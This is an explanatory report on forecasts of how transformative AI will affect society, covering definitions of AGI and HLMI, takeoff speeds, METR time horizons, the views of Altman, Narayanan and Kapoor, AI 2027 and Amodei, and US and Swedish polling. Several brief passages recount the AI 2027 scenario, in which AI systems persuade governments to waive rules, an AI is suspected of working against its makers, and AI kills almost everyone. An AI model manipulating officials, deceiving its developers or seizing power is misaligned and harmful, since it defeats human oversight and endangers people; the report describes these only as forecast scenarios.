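# Expectations of how transformative AI will affect society, and whether its arrival would be sudden

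## What is being forecast and what would count as sudden

Forecasts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society differ widely. Some people expect AI as capable as a skilled human to arrive with little visible effect on ordinary life. Others expect the largest upheaval since the Industrial Revolution, possibly within a few years.

Part of this disagreement goes away once forecasters specify what they are forecasting. Two forecasters may both say "human-level AI" when one means what a machine can do in a laboratory and the other means when jobs will disappear. But forecasters also disagree about substance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organization RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different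 conclusions even when they share definitions.

### Four terms

Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition sets no level of ability, so it includes a collection of narrow programs that together change society enough and excludes a highly capable system that nobody uses.

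The term is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four published definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, because it is unclear what would make a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Some researchers have therefore set numerical thresholds. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defines transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Sarma and colleagues report that others use a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. AI could easily meet the first threshold but not the second, because the work that still needs people could limit growth.

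In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as skilled people, but authors set different thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses a demanding one, requiring a system to match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

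The other two terms, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor, come from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. HLMI exists once machines can do every task without human help, and do it better and at lower cost than people. Full automation of labor arrives when someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the answers forecast when automation will be possible, not whether or when most people will lose their jobs.

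The combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. One would expect the dates to be closer, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Those who answered about full automation had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have considered adoption, despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues, though specialists, make that mistake when they describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the wording of the question excludes.

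Surveys can define even the same term differently. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, HLMI meant machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That standard is much easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply.

### Capability, deployment and societal transformation

Sarma and colleagues divide the process from invention to social change into three stages. The first, capability existence, begins when some system can do the task at all, probably inside the company that built it. The second, operational deployment, begins when widely used products and workflows incorporate the capability, before its broad effects have appeared. The third, societal transformation, begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or the balance of power between states on a significant scale.

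AGI, HLMI and full automation of labor all belong to the capability stage, while transformative AI belongs to the last stage. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast economic change, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

A gap of 15 years would not be unusual by historical standards. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long, since software spreads almost instantly and a capable enough system might help deploy itself. They cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. But that figure measures a shallow kind of deployment, since opening an account takes a minute and reorganizing a hospital around a new tool takes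 years.

For some purposes, the early stage matters most. A system that can find and exploit security flaws is dangerous even when only a few people use it, long before its effects appear in economic statistics. Waiting for economic evidence is less risky for labor and education policy.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who call the arrival of AI "sudden" may mean a jump in capability, fast but continuous growth, or an abrupt effect on society.

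A jump, or discontinuity, is a rise well above the earlier trend. Researchers usually express its size in years of past progress. If a score has been rising by two points a year and a new system adds 20 at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Whether progress looks sudden depends on the score chosen. Language models have seemed to acquire some abilities all at once as they grew, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), whose work Sarma and colleagues summarize, argued that many of these leaps resulted from how the models were scored. Models that go abruptly from failing to passing a strict right-or-wrong test as they grow improve smoothly when scored by how much probability they gave to the right answer.

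Growth can also be very fast without any break. Google DeepMind bases its safety planning on what it calls approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. It does not assume that they will rise smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems start doing the research, research effort may grow so quickly that capabilities make decades of ordinary progress in a few years, while still rising smoothly relative to these inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* allows for surprises under this assumption, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

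Much of the debate about fast growth uses the term "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defines a slow takeoff by economic growth, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. So a person who predicts a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense is predicting an unprecedented economic boom.

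An abrupt effect on society is a change in jobs, prices or power that happens within a short time. It can happen even if AI capability improves smoothly. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, measures their capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months.

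Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings, which is about 30 months. The kind of curve that Kwa and colleagues fit to their data gives the chance that the AI completes a month-long project for an employer. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the time horizon, that chance is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They found that the tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time are roughly a fifth as long as those it completes half the time, which makes β about 0.86.

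| Months elapsed | Time horizon | Chance of completing a 167-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 7% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 19% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 30% |
| about 30 | 167 hours | 50% |
| about 39 | 835 hours | 80% |

The table shows steady growth with no jumps. After 20 months of doubling, the horizon is 32 times as long as at the start, but four out of five month-long projects would still fail and somebody would have to find out which, so the employer keeps the staff. Within roughly another year and a half, the machine succeeds at more than half of these projects, then at four out of five, and the employer may replace a department in one budget round.

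How abrupt the change looks from outside depends on how many employers are in the same position. If some need hour-long tasks done, others day-long tasks and others month-long ones, each doubling helps a new group and the economy changes gradually. More of the change happens at once if a lot of valuable work consists of tasks of similar length or needs the same level of reliability. The example also assumes that nobody can split the month-long project into hour-long pieces. If someone can, the employer benefits from the first day.

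It is an illustration, not a prediction. METR's tests consist mainly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs are messier. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced employee would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The table reaches 16 hours at month 16, so almost half of the climb to a working month is beyond what those tasks can measure well.

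Slow adoption has the opposite effect. Suppose a laboratory's AI goes overnight from hour-long tasks to month-long ones, but only a tenth of firms each year manage to settle the legal liability, retrain their staff and rebuild their procedures around it. The effect then takes ten years to spread, and national statistics show a gentle slope. Sarma and colleagues describe a worrying version in which capability advances quickly inside a few companies and outsiders notice little until those companies decide to release it. Smooth test scores are therefore weak evidence that society will change gradually, and capability may have jumped even if productivity figures are flat.

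### Reading a forecast

Most serious forecasts in this field are probabilities. Forecasts of 20 percent are well calibrated if about one in five of the predicted events happens, so a single event happening does not show that its forecast was wrong. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well on tests of this kind, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or so. It is unclear whether their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away, and few of their forecasts about AGI have resolved so far.

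One common method starts from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. The set of cases that a forecaster counts as similar is the reference class, and the forecast depends heavily on it. A forecaster who compares AI to electricity rather than to smartphone apps will expect it to spread slowly, over decades. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, used only reference classes, ignoring the details of how AI works, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 15 percent chance of transformative AI, rather than AGI, by the same year, using a detailed model of the computing power required.

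A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Suppose an economist puts the chance of very fast economic growth at 40 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is not, and thinks rapid progress has a 25 percent chance. The overall forecast is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 2, or 11.5 percent. A colleague who accepts both conditional figures but thinks rapid progress has a 75 percent chance would forecast 30.5 percent. They disagree only about how likely rapid AI progress is, but a reader who saw just the two overall forecasts could not tell that they agree about its effect on growth.

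A forecast's modal date is the most likely one, and its median date has half the probability on either side. For AI the two can be years apart, because arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come very late or never, which gives the distribution a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving in the first year from now, 14 percent in the second, then 12, 9 and 7, and spread the other 50 percent over everything later. The modal year is the second, though it has an 86 percent chance of being wrong, and the median falls at the end of the fifth.

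The difference between a forecaster's most likely year and their median year has caused confusion. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that basically everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. But it was no longer the median even for Kokotajlo, the lead author. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post announcing the scenario, reports that his median slipped to 2028 during the writing, and that the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031.

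Several newspapers later reported that the team had postponed its forecast, and they counted the delay from 2027. The team replied in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this compared an old mode (the single most likely year) with new figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's next update reported slightly earlier dates again.

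## Predictions of a quiet arrival and predictions of upheaval

The *AI 2027* team's revisions mostly concern when AI will reach certain abilities. That is a separate question from what people outside the laboratories would notice, where predictions range from very little to human extinction.

### A quiet arrival

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a 2025 interview with the venture capital firm a16z that AGI would arrive quietly. Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready* reports that he expects AGI within five years, but thinks it will "go whooshing by" and change the world less than people expect. He argued that people and societies adapt more easily than anyone assumes, and that progress will be more continuous than people thought. He expected this to hold even if AI is doing "kind of crazy AI research".

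This prediction covers the moment when a capability appears and the period just after it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June, Altman (2025) had already written that "the takeoff has started" and remarked on how little strangeness had come with it. But TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his expectation that, looking back in a few decades, "the gradual changes will have amounted to something big". He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear.

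Altman bases his prediction of a quiet arrival mainly on society's ability to adapt, and says little about obstacles to using AI. But a society that adapts quickly may also reorganize itself quickly. "Quiet" could mean that little changes or that people get used to a great deal, and his essay fits the second reading better. On either reading, a surge in unemployment or a financial crisis caused by AI soon after AGI arrived would be evidence against his prediction, but people may never agree on when AGI arrived.

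In the same interview, Altman said that a "really scary giant risk" could still appear, though none has so far. He expects some bad things to happen, and finds it odd that billions of people talk to "the same brain", which may already be affecting society as a whole. So his prediction is about ordinary life around the time AGI arrives, and a disaster some years later would not contradict it.

*The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a critical reply to the essay, objects that Altman is reassuring people about a development that will go badly by default. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a response from a mostly pro-technology newsletter, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and describes the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of his statements to sales pitches.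 OpenAI needs investors to believe that its technology is powerful and the public to believe that it is manageable, and predicting a gentle singularity supports both beliefs. These incentives don't make the prediction false, but Altman offers no model or probabilities to check, so readers have to rely on his judgment more than usual.

### Slow transformation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they reject the idea that AI is a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

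"AI as Normal Technology" divides AI's progress into four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider change in organizations, laws and norms that makes its use beneficial. Each step is limited in how fast it can happen. The steps also depend on each other, since developers learn what to fix from people who use the product.

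Self-driving cars show how this slows innovation. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving software also improves through practice, but developing it took more than two decades because every round of practice on real roads had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think much consequential work is more like driving than chess. Companies rarely write down everything their employees know, and privacy concerns limit what they will share, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry or even each firm. Internal tests are a poor substitute for experience in real settings. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, repeats the essay's example of a tool from the health software company Epic that seemed good at predicting sepsis in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

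Adoption can look faster than it is. Narayanan pointed out in a World Bank presentation that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In September 2025, he and Kapoor added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users had been using its more capable "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. They compare the diffusion of AI to that of electricity, which paid off only after factories changed their layout. They also mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

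Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that once machines do a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do. They expect this work will increasingly consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it. The argument holds only if people remain better or cheaper than machines at some of the new tasks, which they would not be once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will get that far ahead of people who use AI themselves. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their test of persuasion is narrow, and they give little weight to an experiment in which AI got people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily.

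Their thesis concerns deployment and societal transformation, so according to the guide, a breakthrough in AI models tomorrow should not make anyone more skeptical of it. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would be evidence against it. In April 2025 they knew of no example of this, even where regulation was absent, and called the adoption rate a key measure to watch. They also told the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 would look much like the world in 2025.

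The guide says that AI's ability to improve itself won't lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits lie outside the AI and a better technical design cannot remove them. This is in some tension with a footnote, which concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Self-improvement would matter to the thesis only if better AI could loosen those outside limits, so the concession implies that they are less secure than the main text suggests.

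By November 2026 their emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organizational change will set the pace more than capability does, but the four theses that open the essay do not mention "decades". Self-improvement, which the guide had treated as barely worth discussing, is now the first question on their research agenda. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want early warning of AI that can automate AI research, though in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

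The essay also criticizes people on the other side. Kapoor and colleagues sort people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously. Many AI executives consider only the potential, while defenders of existing professions and rules consider only the obstacles and treat those institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to consider both. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think the next step is to ask how to make testing faster.

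Suppose a drug takes ten years, three for discovery and seven for trials. AI that makes discovery instantaneous saves three years. Halving the trials as well cuts the total to three and a half years. The speed of transformation then depends heavily on reform, which makes the newer position harder to test than a forecast of decades. Rapid change in medicine after such reforms would fit the essay, but rapid change in an industry whose rules and organizations had stayed the same would not fit it.

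### Upheaval

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. Each generation helps build the next, so progress accelerates.

AI 2027 does include bottlenecks. In its scenario for March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any human, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because coding is just one part of research. Overall progress doubles, because about half of past AI progress came from increased computing power.

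| Time in the scenario | Algorithmic progress, relative to no AI help | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times as fast | Agents that automate routine parts of some jobs |
| January 2027 | 3 times | Turmoil in the job market for junior programmers; the newest model stays secret |
| March 2027 | 4 times | The superhuman coder also stays secret |
| August 2027 | 25 times | A cheaper version, released in July, has almost ended the hiring of new programmers |
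| September–October 2027 | 50 times | Unemployment is up about one point in a year |

The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and in 2028 both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans production and ordinary rules do not apply. By the end of that year the zones make a million robots a month, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds an AI that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. Astral Codex Ten summarizes the forecast as most of the economy being automated by about 2029.

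*AI 2027* makes predictions about three stages, from capability to societal transformation, and could be wrong about any of them. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates this outlook into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will rapidly transform the world. If each claim had a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a 22 percent chance that all three are true. Someone could also accept the first two claims but reject the third.

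If AI did nearly all the coding and experiments at leading companies and progress still failed to accelerate, that would count against the claim that automating research speeds it up. The forecast of rapid transformation would be wrong if vastly superhuman AI existed for several years while factories and hospitals worked much as before.

At publication, the authors' median forecasts for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder earlier, partly because he now thought such a system would need to complete year-long tasks 80 percent of the time, where he had previously required three-year tasks. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They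 added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers.

In a second scenario, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what they think governments should do. The United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend this outcome rather than predict it, but they consider it plausible enough to aim for. So they too believe institutions could slow AI down, provided governments act before superintelligence exists.

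### Amodei's unemployment forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could raise American unemployment from about 4 percent to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. That would put about 10 to 27 million more people out of work in a labor force of roughly 170 million.

This forecast of societal transformation requires employers to adopt AI within a few years and displaced workers to be slow to find other work. It does not require superintelligence or robot factories. How quickly workers find new jobs matters a lot. In *AI 2027*, AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by October 2027, yet unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point, partly because AI has created new jobs.

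If unemployment is still below 10 percent in mid-2030, the prediction will not have come true, though Amodei said only that unemployment "could" rise that far. A figure above 10 percent would not be enough to confirm the prediction, since an ordinary recession might be the cause. Confirming it would also require checking whether the job losses were concentrated in work that AI had taken over.

Amodei's other writing is less extreme than *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that he has predicted a century of technological progress in a decade, but has said that people who expect even more should "touch grass".

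He has a commercial interest too, because warning that AI will replace millions of workers also advertises Anthropic's products. Altman runs a competing company and has much the same incentives, but he predicts a quiet arrival. We therefore can't infer from an executive's commercial interest whether their forecast is too dramatic or too calm.

### Whether AI could remove the obstacles

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, distinguishes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* between bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, and bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests mainly on the second kind, and they say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. *AI 2027* also includes such obstacles in its scenario, where new medicines still get through the US drug regulator at an "excruciatingly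 slow" speed in 2028. The disagreement is about how long such obstacles last once AI is far more capable than people.

Some barriers to adoption probably would not last. Factories had to reorganize around electric motors, but *Lab vs. Life* suggests that a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to a job as it already exists. New companies and lightly regulated countries could also adopt AI first and outcompete slower rivals, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. Past technologies needed people to work out how to use them, so their history is weaker evidence about an AI that could do that work itself.

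Other obstacles are harder to remove. A better AI may choose better drugs to test, but researchers still have to wait to see how a drug affects patients over several years. A company also needs legal permission to sell the drug, which intelligence alone can't provide.

In *AI 2027*, governments waive the rules because they fear losing an arms race and because very persuasive AI systems encourage them to. The scenario's economic boom therefore depends on a political prediction. *AI as Normal Technology* does not really answer that prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. They do argue that the rivalry between the United States and China had not led either country to adopt AI recklessly, but they were describing 2025, and in the scenario the pressure comes later, from much stronger systems.

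A few zones exempt from the rules might be enough to cause upheaval. *AI 2027* estimates that the economy inside such zones would double in about a year on its own, and faster with outside trade. If it started at a thousandth the size of the rest of the world economy, and the rest didn't grow, the two would be about equal after ten doublings, or about ten years, even if no institution outside the zones had changed. To prevent this, the obstacles would have to hold almost everywhere, or the zones would have to run short of something they need from outside, such as chips, energy or raw materials. The one-year doubling time is itself a forecast, and nobody has seen an economy grow that fast.

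Control also matters, because rules slow AI only while AI systems and their owners obey them. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control without technical breakthroughs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, calls that view "deeply wrong".

On the evidence in these works, the case for slow change is strongest for AI that people must fit into their organizations, especially in regulated work, and weaker for AI that could start and run its own companies. But the upheaval in *AI 2027* also depends on governments allowing it, and more capable AI does not guarantee that they will.

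### Which predictions can be true together

Transformative AI could arrive quietly and still have a very large effect later. AI Futures Project itself expects the public to be unaware of the best AI capabilities as superintelligence approaches. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, and three months later unemployment is still well within its historical range. Someone looking only at unemployment might conclude that Altman had been right, but by then there is a public outcry over a leaked memo about an AI that may be working against its makers.

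Altman's prediction also fits a slow transformation, in which AGI arrives but institutions take decades to make full use of it. Amodei's forecast is much harder to reconcile with that scenario, because unemployment of 10 percent or more by 2030 would require AI to spread through workplaces far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining their view with that of *AI 2027* may be inconsistent, because the two assume different causes of social change. The two views can still predict similar employment figures for a while, so a calm first year after AGI would be little evidence of which is right. Better evidence would be whether hospitals, courts and factories hand over consequential work to AI faster as it improves, and whether governments exempt it from their usual rules.

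## What the public expects and what shapes those expectations

The predictions described so far come mostly from people who build AI or write about it for a living. Pollsters ask the public much vaguer questions, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

### Concern, growth and jobs

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that on June 22–28, 2026, about 52 percent of US adults were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent felt both equally. In 2021 the figures were 37, 18 and 45 percent.

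Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38 to 52 percent. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since then, even though AI has improved greatly. Concern among adults under 30 has kept rising, however, and so has worry about job losses. Either the rise among young adults is too small to change the national figure, or older people have become slightly less concerned.

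Pew's question measures how people feel about AI, and they can be concerned about it without expecting it to transform society. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the surveys with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. The interview's summary attributes the public's worry to two fears that are not economic forecasts: that AI will erode basic human abilities, and that nobody can really control it.

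*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) presents the first monthly results of a newer index that covers the economy more directly. The news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults online between October 1 and 26, 2026. The index combines six questions, on quality of life, society, jobs, economic growth, and support for AI development and for new data centers. It stood at 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, meaning that negative answers outweighed positive ones. Only growth had a positive score. The share who expected AI to speed up growth was 10 points larger than the share who did not, while the share who expected it to create more jobs was 30.4 points smaller.

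"Jobless boom" slightly overstates these answers, because someone who thinks AI will leave the number of jobs unchanged would also reject the statement that it will create more. But *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a more clearly worded poll from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83 percent of US adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 68 percent expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle.

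People are less worried about their own jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. From the second wave on, they asked workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent, but about half of workers put it below 5 percent, so a minority with much higher estimates pulls the average up.

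Even 20 percent may overstate what workers believe. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to about 11 percent a year. Hartley and colleagues cite a 2024 New York Fed survey in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13 percent a year. Together, the two figures would mean that AI accounts for most of the job loss workers fear, which is hard to believe. People may give higher numbers when a question draws their attention to one cause.

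### When Swedes expect AI to change society

Few polls ask the public when they expect AI to change society. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) did so in Sweden, in *When Will AI Transform Society?* They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer online or on paper, and 1,026 (25 percent) replied between June 24 and October 21, 2024. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, chose the period in which they expected it.

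| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| AI performing all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

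Medical breakthroughs were the only development that most Swedes expected. But the high figures for "never" probably overstate how sure people were, because the survey offered only yes or no. Someone who saw a 40 percent chance of mass unemployment would have had to answer that AI would not cause it.

The wording of the item on jobs may also have made people more skeptical, as Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge. The item resembles full automation of labor, which AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected about 70 years later than high-level machine intelligence.

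Swedes disagreed mainly about whether AI would ever do all jobs. Of those who expected it to, almost half expected this within ten years, and only about a fifth thought it would take more than 20. These figures, from the paper's table, do not support its abstract, which says the public expects human-level AI to be more than 20 years away.

More respondents expected an uncontrollable superintelligence (34 percent) than expected machines to match people at every job (28 percent). These answers can be consistent, since a superintelligence might be unable to do physical jobs such as plumbing. But they suggest that many people judged each item separately, without a single picture of the future in mind.

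Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted respondents by their pattern of answers. About 47 percent mostly expected benefits, 42 percent expected medical advances along with unemployment and damage to democracy, and 11 percent expected little change of any kind.

Polling also suggests that few Americans expect AI to leave their daily lives largely unchanged. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, another Elon University survey, Rainie and Anderson (2026) asked US adults in May 2026 how much AI influenced their daily routine. About 18 percent said its influence was already heavy and 45 percent expected it to become so within five years, while 16 percent expected AI never to affect them significantly. A heavy influence on one's routine is a much smaller change than mass unemployment, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and directions might report it.

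### The gap between the public and an AI company's staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, is the most detailed comparison of the public with people inside the industry. It covers 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary by Junghwan Park (2026), the polling company Morning Consult surveyed the adults online between August 11 and 23, 2026, and Anthropic polled its own staff between August 9 and 12. Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff answered questions about 2030.

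One set of questions covered eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about what it will be able to do in 2030.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
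|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of one's own working time that AI will be able to cover by 2030 | 28% (those in work) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of one's own work by 2030 | 5% (those in work) | over half |
| With AI, a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
| Median US economic growth in 2030 implied by the answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

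Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth figures by putting each respondent's answers into an economic model developed in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), so the figures are not respondents' own forecasts. The same five researchers wrote both studies.

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the model, uses nursing as an example. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help draft discharge instructions and might completely take over ordering supplies. It may also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI sorts incoming patients by urgency.

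Sacher and colleagues calculated growth for each respondent from five kinds of belief: which tasks AI can do, how much people use it for them, how much it does without supervision, how much time it saves, and how long displaced workers need to find other work. The model adds up the effects on all tasks to get output. Workers whose tasks disappear are unemployed while they look for jobs in other occupations. The researchers then took the median growth for each group.

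Beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap between the two growth figures, according to a breakdown that Junghwan Park reports from the study's appendix. Suppose, as a simplified example, that people use AI for 40 percent of their working hours. If it halves the time those tasks take, they save 20 percent of their hours and could produce 25 percent more in a full week. If it cuts the time to a quarter, they save 30 percent and could produce 43 percent more. If AI can do the tasks but saves no time, perhaps because someone has to check everything, output doesn't rise. So people who agree about what AI will be able to do may still expect very different economies.

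For comparison, the US economy grew 2.2 percent in 2025. At 5.4 percent a year, it would double in about 13 years, and at 17.1 percent, in about four and a half. The staff figure of 17.1 percent is close to the 19 percent a year that Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade.

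Most Americans probably don't expect growth of 5.4 percent. When a forecasting panel that included members of the public was asked about growth directly, the median answer in each of its groups was 2.5 percent (see the next section). People may not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or the model may overestimate the growth those beliefs imply. The model also leaves out recessions, policy responses and highly capable robots, among other things. Some economists who reviewed it thought its most extreme scenario, with growth of 15 percent a year, was better read as a thought experiment, but more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

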